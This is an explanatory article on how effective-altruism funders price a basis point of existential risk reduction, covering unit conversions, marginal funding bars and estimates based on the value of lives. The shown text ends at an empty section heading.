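# Willingness to pay per basis point of existential risk reduction

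## What is being priced, and in which units

An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity would never recover, such as extinction. Some philanthropists who want to make such a catastrophe less likely decide which projects are worth funding by estimating the most a funder should pay to lower its probability by 0.01 percentage points, which bankers call a basis point. This maximum is usually called willingness to pay per basis point.

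In November 2021, Linchuan Zhang, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities who writes as Linch, asked on the EA Forum how many 2021 dollars, or the equivalent in working time, effective altruists should rationally trade for a reduction of one basis point (0.01 percentage points) in existential risk. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. The payer would be a large funder that shares the movement's aims and has cash available, such as the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In the discussion, Zhang set the period at the next hundred years, to match the estimates in *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk. Answers were to use models about as good as those funders have now or will have soon. Changing any of these details, for example by assuming a richer payer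 or a longer period, would change the price.

### What counts as an existential risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) follows Ord in counting both human extinction and any irreversible decline in humanity's potential. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would qualify even if everyone survived it. The paper adds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition is broader because it also includes other sentient life.

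Neither version settles how much of the future a catastrophe must destroy. Zhang first required a "drastic" loss of potential, but found the word too vague and instead defined a catastrophe as anything that permanently held the future below 90% of the best possible one. A reader objected that this would class many long and happy futures as catastrophes, since they might fall far short of the best possible one. Zhang then changed the threshold to 50% of what Earth-originating life would otherwise be capable of. The objection to this was that the future might well be worth less than half of its potential even without a catastrophe.

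One participant suggested avoiding the problem by pricing extinction alone. Suppose an asteroid has a 0.01% chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone, and only the funder will notice it in time. How much should the funder pay to deflect it? The funder can then judge separately how bad a dictatorship or a permanent collapse would be by comparison. Zhang could imagine most safety researchers giving nearly the same probabilities whatever share of humanity's potential a catastrophe had to destroy to count as existential, but could also imagine large differences. Another participant expected to give similar probabilities at every threshold from 1% to 99%, because they thought most existential catastrophes would destroy far more than 99% of that potential. If that is right, pricing can use a loose definition of existential risk as the probability of an event that causes human extinction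 or permanently destroys most of the future's potential value.

### Why "0.01%" has to mean percentage points

A fall in risk from 10.00% to 9.99% is an absolute reduction of one basis point. A relative reduction of 0.01% would take the same risk from 10.00% to 9.999%, which is a tenth as much. In everyday English, "a 0.01% reduction" can mean either. Zhang's *.01% Fund* (2022) later proposed a grantmaking fund built around the unit. A reader asked which one the name meant, and the answer was percentage points, the absolute measure.

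A price per relative reduction would be hard to use because the absolute reduction it bought would depend on how large the buyer thought the risk was. Michael Aird's database of existential risk estimates, last updated in 2020, gives Ord's estimate of the total risk over the coming century as about 1 in 6 and the philosopher Will MacAskill's estimate for the twenty-first century as 1%. A relative cut of 0.01% is about a sixth of a basis point on Ord's estimate and a hundredth of one on MacAskill's. If both agreed to pay $100 million for that cut, the absolute reductions they were buying would differ by a factor of about 17. An absolute unit fixes the quantity, though they could still disagree about whether a project delivers it.

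Project proposals usually describe risk reduction in relative terms. For example, a vaccine platform might block some fraction of the existential risk from engineered pandemics. Converting that fraction into an absolute reduction in basis points requires an estimate of how large the risk is.

basis points gained = 10,000 × probability of the catastrophe × fraction of it removed

A worked example in the discussion of *.01% Fund* is a project that removes about 5% of a particular 3% risk. The reduction is 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.05, or 15 basis points. At $100 million per basis point, the project would be worth up to $1.5 billion. The 15 basis points are the fall in the probability of that one catastrophe, which is close to the fall in total risk as long as the other risks are small.

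Annual rates also cause confusion, because the unit is a change in the probability of catastrophe over the whole period. If other risks were small, a project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points in every year of a century would reduce the total risk by close to 100 basis points. A funder who mistook the annual figure for the total would undervalue the project a hundredfold.

### The same price in other units

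Writers on the subject quote prices in several forms, and a single example connects them. Take $100 million per basis point.

At $100 million per basis point, a billion dollars buys 10 basis points. Some analysts prefer this inverse form, basis points per billion dollars, written bp/G$. A higher number means a cheaper reduction, since 1 bp/G$ is $1 billion per basis point and 10 bp/G$ is $100 million.

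Going from certain doom to certain safety is a change of 100 percentage points, or 10,000 basis points. A price of $100 million per basis point is therefore equivalent to $1 trillion per world saved.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* (2023) uses a smaller unit, the microdoom, which it defines as a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. A basis point is one in ten thousand, or 100 microdooms, so a price of $100 million per basis point equals $1 million per microdoom. The microdoom suits individual careers and modest grants, few of which could plausibly reduce the risk by a whole basis point.

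These conversions are exact for a single number but fail for the average of an uncertain estimate. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), a review commissioned by the charity analysts SoGive, Nuño Sempere modelled the cost of reducing risk through technical research on AI safety, with wide ranges for every input. The median was $26.7 million per basis point, but the mean was about $94 billion, because in a few simulated cases the research achieves almost nothing and the cost per basis point is nearly infinite. Averaging the inverse gave 0.136 basis points per million dollars, or about $7.4 million per basis point. For a funder with a fixed sum to spend and an interest in the expected reduction in risk, the average of basis points per dollar is the relevant one, because multiplying it by the sum gives the expected number of basis points bought.

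### The next basis point

Willingness to pay per basis point applies to the next basis point on offer, whose cost can differ greatly from the average cost of those already bought. Suppose a funder's first billion dollars buys 50 basis points and its second buys 10. The average cost is then about $33 million per basis point, but the marginal cost over the second billion is $100 million. If the funder used the average to judge another project at the $100 million rate, it would underestimate the project's cost per basis point by about two-thirds.

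*.01% Fund* gives an upper price of $1 billion per basis point, which two readers scaled up. One multiplied it by a hundred, got $100 billion for a percentage point, and thought that was a poor buy and probably more than the whole movement had. Another multiplied it by ten thousand, got $10 trillion to avert a certain extinction, and called that a bargain at less than a fifth of the world's annual output. Zhang replied to the first that average and marginal benefits differ, since the next billion may achieve much less if the first $10 billion goes to very good projects. Both readers had applied the price of one basis point to a hundred or ten thousand of them. "Dollars per world saved" can lead to the same mistake, because it multiplies a marginal price by 10,000 even though nobody expects that price to hold for all 10,000 basis points.

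A funder can turn its willingness to pay into a funding bar, a cost per basis point above which it declines a project. The metaphor is awkward because a higher figure makes the bar easier to clear. Every project that passes at $100 million per basis point also passes at $1 billion.

### What the price is for

Zhang wanted a price per basis point to decide which risks deserved any research. Suppose reducing existential risk by one basis point is worth $X. Aird records Ord's estimate that an asteroid or comet has about a one-in-a-million chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2120. That is a hundredth of a basis point, so eliminating the risk is worth at most 1% of $X. Ord's estimate for climate change is about one in a thousand, or 10 basis points, so eliminating that risk is worth at most 10 times $X. If every realistic project against asteroids costs far more than 1% of $X, an organisation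 concerned with existential risk can assign its researchers to something else.

With $X at $100 million, the ceilings are $1 million for asteroids and $1 billion for climate change. The low asteroid ceiling does not rule out every project. In the forum discussion, Zhang imagined one that removed a tenth of the asteroid risk for $100,000. That is a reduction of a thousandth of a basis point, at exactly $100 million per basis point. Zhang thought it a pretty good deal if it had negligible downside and needed little supervision.

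The argument covers only the direct effect on existential risk. A project on climate change or asteroids may also be worth funding for the near-term harm it prevents or for what people learn from it. Indirect effects on existential risk can also be larger than direct ones. Aird quotes an interview in which Ord guessed that existential risk would be 0.1 to 1 percentage points lower over a century in which climate change was not a problem, partly because international tension would fall and people now working on the climate could turn to other dangers. That guess would raise the ceiling to between 10 and 100 times $X.

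The ceilings are also only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. Ord put the risk from unaligned AI at about 10%, or 1,000 basis points, which allows spending of up to 1,000 times $X. James Fodor, in a critique of Ord's book that Aird lists alongside it, estimated 0.05% for one route to an AI catastrophe, which lowers the ceiling for that route to 5 times $X. Ord presented his numbers as orders of magnitude and warned readers not to treat them as precise. The method can therefore set aside a risk whose projects cost a thousand times the ceiling, but it is little help when they cost three times the ceiling.

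### The funders and the main figures

Three organisations recur in attempts to put a value on $X. One is Open Philanthropy, the payer Zhang had in mind, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It reports having helped Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind the foundation Good Ventures, give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

The Long-Term Future Fund worked on a far smaller scale, funding early and speculative projects. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) reports that the fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. Its managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) explains that they had other work they thought more valuable, and that several other grantmakers now run large AI safety programmes. Prices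 based on the quality of the fund's grants therefore reflect a market that has since changed.

The usual figure for the cost of saving a life comes from GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the average for grants made in 2022–2024 at $3,500 to $5,500, depending on the charity. According to GiveWell, Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in 2017. This history helps explain why comparisons with the cost of saving a life are so common in this field.

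One of the best-known figures is $200 trillion per world saved, which Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimated in a podcast interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*). Dividing by 10,000 gives $20 billion per basis point. Other published prices are much lower or much higher, mostly because the methods differ. Removing the whole asteroid risk would be worth $54,000 at the lowest single figure and $1 trillion at the highest.

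| Price per basis point | Source | Method |
|---|---|---|
| $5.4 million | Sempere, published 2026 | Divide all the money available for reducing existential risk by all the risk |
| $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | Sempere, published 2026 | Divide the cost of the AI safety field so far by the risk it may have removed |
| $25 million to $1 billion | Zhang ($100 million to $1 billion) and others on the EA Forum, 2021 | Judge what the next grants would buy |
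| About $3 billion | Sempere, published 2026 | Cost the largest project humanity could mount and divide by 10,000 |
| $3.5 billion | An answer on the EA Forum, 2021 | Multiply the cost of saving a life by the present lives saved in expectation |
| $20 billion | Open Philanthropy, in Wiblin and Harris | Estimate the least cost-effective spending the funder expects to make |
| $70 billion to $100 trillion | Sempere on the EA Forum, 2021 | Value present and future lives, with a discount for later years |

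## Three different questions called willingness to pay

Published prices differ partly because "willingness to pay" can mean several things. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (published in July 2026 but written some years earlier), Sempere separates three questions that a price per basis point might answer.

One question is how much averting a catastrophe would be worth. The total is the number of people who would otherwise die times the dollar value of a life, and a basis point is worth one ten-thousandth of that. Sempere suggests valuing each year of life at $50,000 to $100,000 or more. If eight billion people have forty years left on average, a basis point is worth over $1 trillion. This figure is useful when a society is deciding how much income to give up for safety. The economics paper *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* takes this approach and notes that in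 a similar model, society's willingness to pay to avoid Covid-19 deaths was 28% of GDP.

Another question is how much to pay for a basis point if a life is worth no more than it costs to save one through global health charities, about $5,000. The $3.5 billion answer on the EA Forum used this method. This comparison helps a donor choose between global health and existential risk.

The remaining question is how cheaply a funder can reduce existential risk if it spends its money as well as possible. The answer depends on the funder's budget and the available projects, not on the value of a life. Sempere argues that this is the relevant question for a donor who has already decided to fund existential risk reduction and is choosing which projects to support.

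| Figure | What determines it | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a basis point | How much people value their lives | How much a society should give up for safety |
| Global health benchmark | The cost of saving a life through health charities | Whether to fund global health or existential risk |
| Funding bar | The budget and the available projects | Which existential risk projects to fund |

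Sempere illustrates the difference with headphones, having once estimated that a good pair provided $6,000 to $100,000 of value through better mental health and productivity. Sempere would probably have paid $6,000 if there had been no other option, but excellent headphones cost less than $500, so nobody who knows the market should pay that much. Sempere suspects that many people have confused value with price in this way and so have overvalued projects meant to protect the long-term future.

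The analogy is imperfect because someone buying headphones needs only one pair and can keep the rest of the money. A funder keeps buying basis points until its budget runs out, and each tends to cost more than the one before. Its bar is therefore the price of the last basis point it can afford, which may be far above that of the cheapest.

### How a limited budget sets the bar

Suppose a funder has $1 billion to spend on existential risk and four projects to choose from. The numbers are invented.

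| Project | Cost | Risk reduction | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 million | 10 bp | $20 million |
| B | $300 million | 6 bp | $50 million |
| C | $500 million | 5 bp | $100 million |
| D | $400 million | 2 bp | $200 million |

The funder should fund the cheapest reductions first. Projects A, B and C use up the whole budget and reduce risk by 21 basis points. To pay for D, the funder would have to take $400 million from C, which would lose four basis points to gain two if C can shrink in proportion. The funder should therefore decline D, even though its two basis points would be worth $7 billion at the global health benchmark of $3.5 billion each.

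Suppose a fifth project offers one basis point for $80 million. Moving the money from C to this project loses 0.8 basis points and gains one, so the funder should accept. The threshold is $100 million per basis point, the cost of the last project the budget covers.

Open Philanthropy has used the same reasoning in global health. Emily Oehlsen (2024), who was its managing director, describes in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* how it set a bar for these grants. Open Philanthropy estimated the return on the least cost-effective dollar it expected to spend, and made a grant only if it expected a higher return. If it consistently failed to find such grants, it lowered the bar in small steps.

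Oehlsen illustrates the principle with a grantmaker choosing between malaria treatment in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer treatment in the United States. Malaria killed about 387,000 people under 20 in the region in 2019, and a year of preventive medicine costs only $5 to $6.50 per child. The grantmaker funds the best malaria programmes first, then less cost-effective ones. It begins to fund both causes when another dollar for malaria would save no more children than a dollar for cancer. Oehlsen adds that no existing philanthropic organisation is large enough to reach that point.

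For projects that can grow or shrink, calculus gives the general rule. Let xᵢ be the money the funder gives to project i, and let rᵢ(xᵢ) be the number of basis points by which that project reduces risk. With a budget of B, the funder's problem is:

maximise r₁(x₁) + r₂(x₂) + … + rₙ(xₙ), subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = B

The standard method is to add a term that penalises overspending, with an unknown multiplier λ:

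L = r₁(x₁) + … + rₙ(xₙ) + λ(B − x₁ − … − xₙ)

Setting the derivative with respect to each xᵢ to zero gives:

rᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ for every project that receives money

Here rᵢ′(xᵢ) is the reduction that one more dollar would buy from project i. At the optimum, it is the same for every funded project. A project that receives nothing must offer λ or less on its first dollar, or the funder would have given it something. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, an EA Forum post, explains that if one risk offered a better return than another, money would flow to it until the returns were equal.

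The multiplier λ is the extra reduction, in basis points, that the funder would get from one more dollar of budget. The funding bar is therefore 1/λ dollars per basis point. This is the shadow price of a basis point, the cost of the last one the budget can buy.

The rule assumes that each project has diminishing returns and that the risk reductions from different projects can be added together. It can mislead when a project achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size. The first dollar towards a $200 million vaccine factory may not reduce risk, so the funder has to judge the factory as a whole.

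### Average cost and marginal cost

A single curve can stand for all the projects together, ordered from best to worst. As an illustration only, suppose that a total spend of S reduces risk by

R(S) = 100 · ln(1 + S/$1 billion) basis points

where ln is the natural logarithm. The derivative is 100/(1 + S/$1 billion) basis points per billion dollars. Inverting it gives the marginal cost:

1/R′(S) = $10 million × (1 + S/$1 billion) per basis point

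The first basis point costs about $10 million, and each further billion dollars spent raises the price of the next basis point by $10 million.

| Budget | Total reduction | Average cost per bp | Funding bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 69 bp | $14 million | $20 million |
| $10 billion | 240 bp | $42 million | $110 million |
| $50 billion | 393 bp | $127 million | $510 million |

With $10 billion, the funder pays an average of about $42 million per basis point, but should accept projects costing up to $110 million per basis point. If it used the average as its cutoff, it would stop after spending about $3.2 billion and reduce risk by 143 basis points instead of 240.

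Using the global health benchmark as the bar would cause the opposite mistake. If the funder accepted anything up to $3.5 billion per basis point and grantees charged that much, $10 billion would buy fewer than three basis points. In practice some of its grants would be much more cost-effective than that, but the bar would not help the funder prioritize them.

One answer in Zhang's forum discussion, *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), made the same distinction using guesses about real funding. The respondent assumed that effective altruists had $50 billion and estimated how much losing some of it would raise existential risk over the next century. Losing all of it would raise the risk from 10% to 17%, or 700 basis points at an average of about $71 million each. Losing only the last $2 billion would raise it from 10% to 10.13%, or 13 basis points at about $154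 million each. The respondent concluded that funders should accept any project that costs less than $154 million per basis point, and suspected that most existing grants already met this standard because the figure was for the last money to be spent.

These guesses and the logarithmic curve imply different rates of diminishing returns. At $50 billion, the curve puts the bar at four times the average cost, while the respondent's figures put it at about twice. There is some reason to start with a logarithm. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, another forum post, sets out a common way to estimate the good that an extra dollar does. The estimate is the product of three factors: the importance of the problem, the share of it that a given percentage increase in resources would solve, and the percentage increase that a dollar represents. If the first two stay constant, the return on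 an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the resources already committed, so total returns are logarithmic.

Other curves are plausible. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* considers a world in which opportunities follow a Pareto distribution, with a few far better than the rest. The return on the next dollar then falls by a roughly fixed percentage for each 1% increase in spending. If that return is inversely proportional to the square root of spending, the marginal cost is always twice the average, close to the respondent's guess. A fivefold increase in the budget would then multiply the bar by about 2.2, compared with 4.6 when the budget in the logarithmic example grows from $10 billion to $50 billion. Nobody has measured the curve for existential risk, so the accuracy of a bar derived this way depends on a guess about the curve's shape.

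### The dispute over cost and value

In the same forum discussion, one commenter proposed starting from the value of lives. If there are N people and a project removes a fraction δ of an existential risk r, the project saves δrN lives in expectation. The commenter would pay up to δr · u(N) for it, where u(N) is the dollar value of N lives. They thought this made more sense than first choosing a price for a basis point and then looking at what projects cost.

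If eight billion people face a 10% existential risk, a project that removes a thousandth of that risk reduces it by one basis point and saves 800,000 lives in expectation. At $5,000 a life, the commenter's limit would be $4 billion, and at a higher value of life it could easily exceed all the money that effective altruists had.

Zhang objected that cost is not the same as value, and that funders concerned with the long-term future had far less than the sums the formula implied. The commenter answered that economics already handles this by maximising value subject to a budget constraint. A project is worth buying if it costs less than its value, but a funder who can't afford every such project should choose the combination that does the most good. Michael Wiebe, another EA Forum writer, similarly describes effective altruism as a whole as dividing a budget to maximise social welfare.

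Both sides were right about part of the problem. Let v be the dollar value of a basis point, and suppose the funder can keep any money it does not spend on existential risk. It should choose its spending S to

maximise v · R(S) − S, subject to S ≤ B

If the budget is large enough, the funder spends until another dollar buys exactly one dollar's worth of risk reduction. This happens when v · R′(S) = 1, so the last basis point costs v. The commenter's limit is then the correct bar. If the money runs out earlier, economists say that the budget binds. The last basis point then costs 1/R′(B), which is less than v. Both cases fit in one line:

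funding bar = the lower of v and 1/R′(B)

When the budget binds, v has no effect on the bar. Doubling the value of every life doubles the value of every project and leaves their ranking unchanged, so the funder funds the same ones. Another participant made the same point by saying that effective altruists would spend the same amount even if the whole galaxy were also at stake.

Sempere had also changed approach during the discussion, first calculating prices of $70 billion and more from the value of present and future lives, then adding that these were upper bounds that would not be reached, because there were probably cheaper ways to reduce risk. The number to estimate was therefore the cost of those cheaper projects.

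### Should a funder spend until a basis point costs $20 billion?

Zhang argued in the discussion that if effective altruists valued the world at Open Philanthropy's $200 trillion, they should keep spending until another basis point of risk reduction cost $20 billion. This applies the textbook rule that people buy more of something until the next unit costs as much as it is worth to them.

The rule is correct for a buyer who has enough money to reach that point. On the logarithmic curve, the marginal cost reaches $20 billion per basis point only after the funder has spent about $2 trillion and reduced risk by some 760 basis points. A funder with $3 trillion should spend $2 trillion and keep the rest. A funder with $50 billion runs out of money when a basis point costs $510 million. If it accepted projects costing up to $20 billion per basis point, it could fund some that are nearly 40 times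 as expensive per basis point as the ones it would have to turn away.

The real budget was much closer to $50 billion. Another participant pointed out that effective altruists had perhaps that much, or as little as $8 billion by an earlier estimate. Zhang had also noticed that the rule did not fit the facts. Projects that just missed out on funding seemed to reduce risk for far less than $20 billion per basis point, as one would expect if the budget were binding.

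Zhang's claim is true on one reading. If a funder arrives at $200 trillion by estimating what its own last dollars will buy and multiplying by 10,000, then $20 billion is its bar by definition. The number then describes the funder's opportunities, so it isn't independent evidence of how much the funder should spend. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* suggests that Open Philanthropy's figure was for comparison with global development. Someone could think that spending $20 billion on one basis point beats spending it on global health and still expect to find much cheaper basis points.

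### When one budget covers several causes

So far the funder has had a separate budget for existential risk. A donor who is also willing to fund health charities could spend the money there instead, so the global health benchmark limits what that donor should pay for a basis point.

A donor with $50 billion who counts only people alive today and accepts the $3.5 billion benchmark should spend the whole amount on reducing existential risk, because on the logarithmic curve a basis point would cost $3.5 billion only after $349 billion of spending. The funding bar is then $510 million per basis point. The benchmark determines which cause the donor supports but doesn't affect the bar.

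Suppose instead that every project is a hundred times less effective than the curve assumes. The first basis point now costs about $1 billion, and each $1 billion spent raises the price by another $1 billion. After the donor has spent $2.5 billion, the next basis point costs $3.5 billion, and the donor does better to give the other $47.5 billion to global health, provided health charities can use that much without becoming less cost-effective. In that case the benchmark is also the funding bar. The choice between causes therefore depends heavily on how effective existential risk projects are, which is the number donors know least about.

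Dividing a budget between existential risk and health also requires an exchange rate between the two kinds of benefit. Wiebe notes that comparing current and future lives requires common units, and that uncertainty about the exchange rate makes the best division of the budget uncertain too. A doner who counts future generations would value a basis point much more highly and could justify spending far more on existential risk before turning to health. Choosing among existential risk projects requires no exchange rate as long as basis points are equally valuable, because every project provides the same kind of benefit.

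Large funders often avoid the comparison by dividing their money between causes first. The method Oehlsen describes covered Open Philanthropy's work on global health and wellbeing, and the organisation handled global catastrophic risks separately. Within a division, funders do try to make marginal spending equally cost-effective across opportunities. GiveWell reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, partly because a new estimate put their cost-effectiveness threshold at about the same level as that of Coefficient Giving's other global health opportunities. If either group had been clearly more cost-effective at the margin, moving money to it would have done more good.

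### What follows for donors and grantmakers

If a grantmaker does its job well, small donors gain little by asking which of its recommendations is best. In *Stop asking “how good is this” to decide between donation opportunities*, an adviser explains that all the donations their team recommends should be equally valuable on the margin. If an opportunity is much better than the funding bar, the team will make sure it gets enough money whether or not any particular donor gives. An extra gift to it frees someone else's money for a project near the bar. The adviser allows for exceptions, such as legal limits.

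Zach Stein-Perlman (2026) argues in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* that most of the value in grantmaking comes from finding or creating projects far better than the bar, and that sorting borderline cases matters much less. Suppose the bar is $100 million per basis point and a grantmaker finds a $1 million project that is ten times as cost-effective. The project reduces risk by a tenth of a basis point, which would cost $10 million at the bar, so finding it is worth $9 million to the funder. Correctly rejecting a $1 million project that falls 10% short of the bar saves the equivalent of only $100,000.

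The calculation changes when money is not the only scarce resource, as Sempere acknowledges. Zhang pointed out that very small grants also use up the time of the people who find and assess them. The derivation can include this by adding a second constraint, on staff hours. A project is then worth funding only if it reduces risk by at least as much as the same money and hours could elsewhere. If an hour of a grantmaker's time is worth $1,000 to the funder, a $100,000 grant that takes 50 hours to assess effectively costs $150,000, so it has to reduce risk by 50% more than its dollar cost alone would require. For a $100 million grant, the same 50 hours would make almost no difference.

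## Figures based on the value of lives

The most direct way to price a basis point of existential risk reduction is to multiply the expected number of lives it saves by a dollar figure per life. That figure can be the cost of saving a life or the value people place on their own lives, but neither sets a threshold for what to fund. The results range from a few billion dollars to more money than exists, mostly because people disagree about whose lives to count.

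### Counting only people alive today

Khorton, a participant in Zhang's 2021 forum discussion, used a population of 7 billion and a cost of about $5,000 to save a life through the best health charities:

7 billion × 0.0001 × $5,000 = $3.5 billion per basis point

Khorton thought that donors with perfect knowledge should probably be willing to spend up to this amount even if they cared little about future people. With eight billion people and GiveWell's more recent average of $3,500 to $5,500 per life, the amount is $2.8 billion to $4.4 billion per basis point.

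Participants gave reasons for both higher and lower figures. A donor might think that killing eight billion people is far more than twice as bad as killing four billion, because nobody would be left to recover. But some projects, such as a bunker that lets a few thousand survivors rebuild civilisation, reduce existential risk without saving many people alive today. Work whose benefits come more than 20 years from now also saves fewer present lives.

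The timing of a catastrophe matters because people alive today will age and die anyway. A commenter on *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, an EA Forum post, pointed out that calculations like Khorton's don't account for this. If everyone alive had exactly 40 years left, each person would lose only 10 years in a catastrophe 30 years from now. Reducing that risk by a basis point would therefore be worth a quarter as much as reducing an immediate risk by the same amount.

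A near-term catastrophe has the opposite effect, because it also makes health charities less valuable. A reader of a post by SoGive noted that saving a life usually adds about 40 years. If extinction were five years away, a charity would have to save lives for £625 each to do as much good per pound as it normally does at £5,000. The adjustment is this large only if extinction is almost certain. A 10% chance of extinction in five years would reduce the expected gain from 40 years to 36.5 and raise Khorton's figure by about 10%.

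Another commenter on the same EA Forum post used a cost per life of about $3,000 and calculated a figure of $234 billion per percentage point of risk reduction, or $2.3 billion per basis point. The commenter guessed that the next percentage point might cost as little as $10 billion and the one after that $100 billion or more. Since the world might well spend over $100 billion on reducing existential risk in the coming decades, a donor who cared only about people alive today could easily conclude that malaria nets are a better buy.

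### Adding future generations

Sempere extended Khorton's calculation in the same 2021 discussion. Suppose the population stays at N forever and a year of its existence is worth X dollars per person. Each later year counts for a fraction d less than the one before, so the years are worth N·X, then N·X·(1 − d), then N·X·(1 − d)², and so on. The series adds up to N·X/d, which gives:

price per basis point = 0.0001 × N × X / d

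Sempere worked out three cases.

| Population N | Payment X | Discount rate d | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | $5,000 | 5% | $70 billion |
| 10 billion | $10,000 | 3% | $333 billion |
| 10 billion | $10,000 | 0.01% | $100 trillion |

The last two cases differ only in the discount rate, d, which changes the price by a factor of 300. The future is worth 1/d years at full value, which is 20 years at 5%, 33 at 3% and 10,000 at 0.01%. At a rate of 100%, only the first year counts, and the formula gives $3.5 billion with Khorton's inputs.

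The rate can reflect caring less about people who live later, or expecting an unavoidable risk of extinction every year. Sempere chose 0.01% to represent a central planner for the whole world who cared almost equally about every generation.

The formula's units are inconsistent because it adds X for every person in every year, while $5,000 is roughly the cost of saving a whole life. Spreading $5,000 over 40 years gives $125 a year, which lowers the first case from $70 billion to $1.75 billion. This is below Khorton's figure because a 5% discount rate also reduces the value of the later years of people already alive.

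Sempere raised a different concern, that the formula overstates the price if other risks remain high, because humanity would then probably not survive long enough to benefit. Simulations that allowed for this gave a range of $99 billion to $330 trillion for a one-off reduction of one basis point over a century.

One participant objected that assuming a steady population made the model too unrealistic to be much help. Sempere partly agreed, but thought the assumption understated the value of the future. It could also overstate it if the population shrinks. In the second case, a population growing by 1% a year raises the price from $333 billion to about $490 billion, and one shrinking by 1% a year lowers it to about $250 billion. The third case is far more sensitive. A population shrinking by 0.5% a year lowers the price from $100 trillion to about $2 trillion, and one growing by even 0.02%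 a year makes it infinite.

SoGive did not apply a discount rate. It multiplied the number of beings that extinction would destroy by its standard of £5,000 per life saved. It estimated that number at between 8 billion, roughly the present population, and 5 × 10⁵⁵. One ten-thousandth of the resulting values gives a range of £4 billion to £2.5 × 10⁵⁵ per basis point. For comparison, SoGive estimated all the money in the world at between £10¹³ and £10¹⁴.

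Almost all of the range comes from assumptions about how long the future lasts, how many beings are alive at once and which of them matter morally. The low end includes only people alive now. The high end allows for up to 100 billion years, with humanity possibly spreading through the Local Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own. SoGive also tried a modest future of 800,000 years and 10¹⁴ beings. That gives £50 trillion for a basis point of humanity's total risk, but £30 billion for a basis point of this century's risk if later centuries remain as dangerous. A reader suggested that even the largest future might be worth less than it seems, because another civilisation might fill the same galaxies if humans died out.

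### Does a larger future always raise the price?

These calculations include future people in the value of a basis point, but leave them out when using the cost of saving a life today. That is inconsistent if the people saved today go on to have descendants. The economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden discuss this problem in a 2025 book chapter, which the forum post *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* summarises.

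In one model, cultural norms determine how many children people have, so a population that loses 1% of its members remains 1% smaller than it would have been. Likewise, saving 800,000 of today's eight billion people makes every future generation 0.01% larger. Reducing extinction risk by one basis point raises the expected size of every future generation by the same proportion. Health charities could achieve this increase for $4 billion, at $5,000 per life saved, whether the future contains a trillion people or 10⁵⁰.

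In another model, the number of children people have depends on their wages and wealth. Unless extra people came with extra capital, such as tools and buildings, wages would fall and change how many children people had. Alexandrie and Eden estimate that saving a life and providing its share of capital costs about $45,000, which implies $36 billion per basis point. They do not recommend this scheme, which they call unconventional and perhaps politically impractical. The calculation also holds only if the model remains accurate indefinitely.

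Much higher prices make more sense in a third model, where natural resources limit the population. The population then recovers from any disaster short of extinction, so saving individual lives has no lasting effect on its size. But a donor could still enlarge every future generation by permanently expanding the supply of resources, and would need to compare the cost of doing that with the price of reducing existential risk. A donor who cares about the distant future should therefore ask what else could improve it before accepting a price in the trillions.

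### What a life is worth to a government

Governments use much higher figures for a life because they estimate what citizens would pay for their own safety. American agencies mainly study how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. Suppose workers want $1,000 a year to accept an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. Ten thousand such workers would receive $10 million a year in total, and one would be expected to die. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life.

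The 1 in 10,000 chance in this example is one basis point of personal risk. Extinction would kill everyone, so a basis point of extinction risk adds one basis point to each person's risk of death. If 340 million Americans would each pay $1,000 to avoid that added risk, avoiding it is worth $340 billion to the United States.

*Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021), a podcast interview, uses a lower value of $4 million per life. At that value, saving all Americans would be worth about $1,300 trillion, and reducing the risk by one basis point would be worth $130 billion. Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, combined this with Ord's estimate of a one in six risk over the century. Removing 1% of that risk, or about 17 basis points, would be worth up to $2.2 trillion in American lives alone.

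*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a book chapter by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, gives a more detailed calculation. They consider a ten-year American programme costing up to $400 billion that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and AI safety research. They expect it to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 10 basis points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, which is a much broader category than existential catastrophe.

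With a world population of under nine billion, such an event would kill an American with a probability of at least 5/9. The programme would therefore save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation:

330 million × 0.001 × 5/9 ≈ 181,500 lives

At $7 million each, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion, or about $65 billion per basis point, and the programme still passes a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more likely. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

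### Does the price depend on how likely extinction is?

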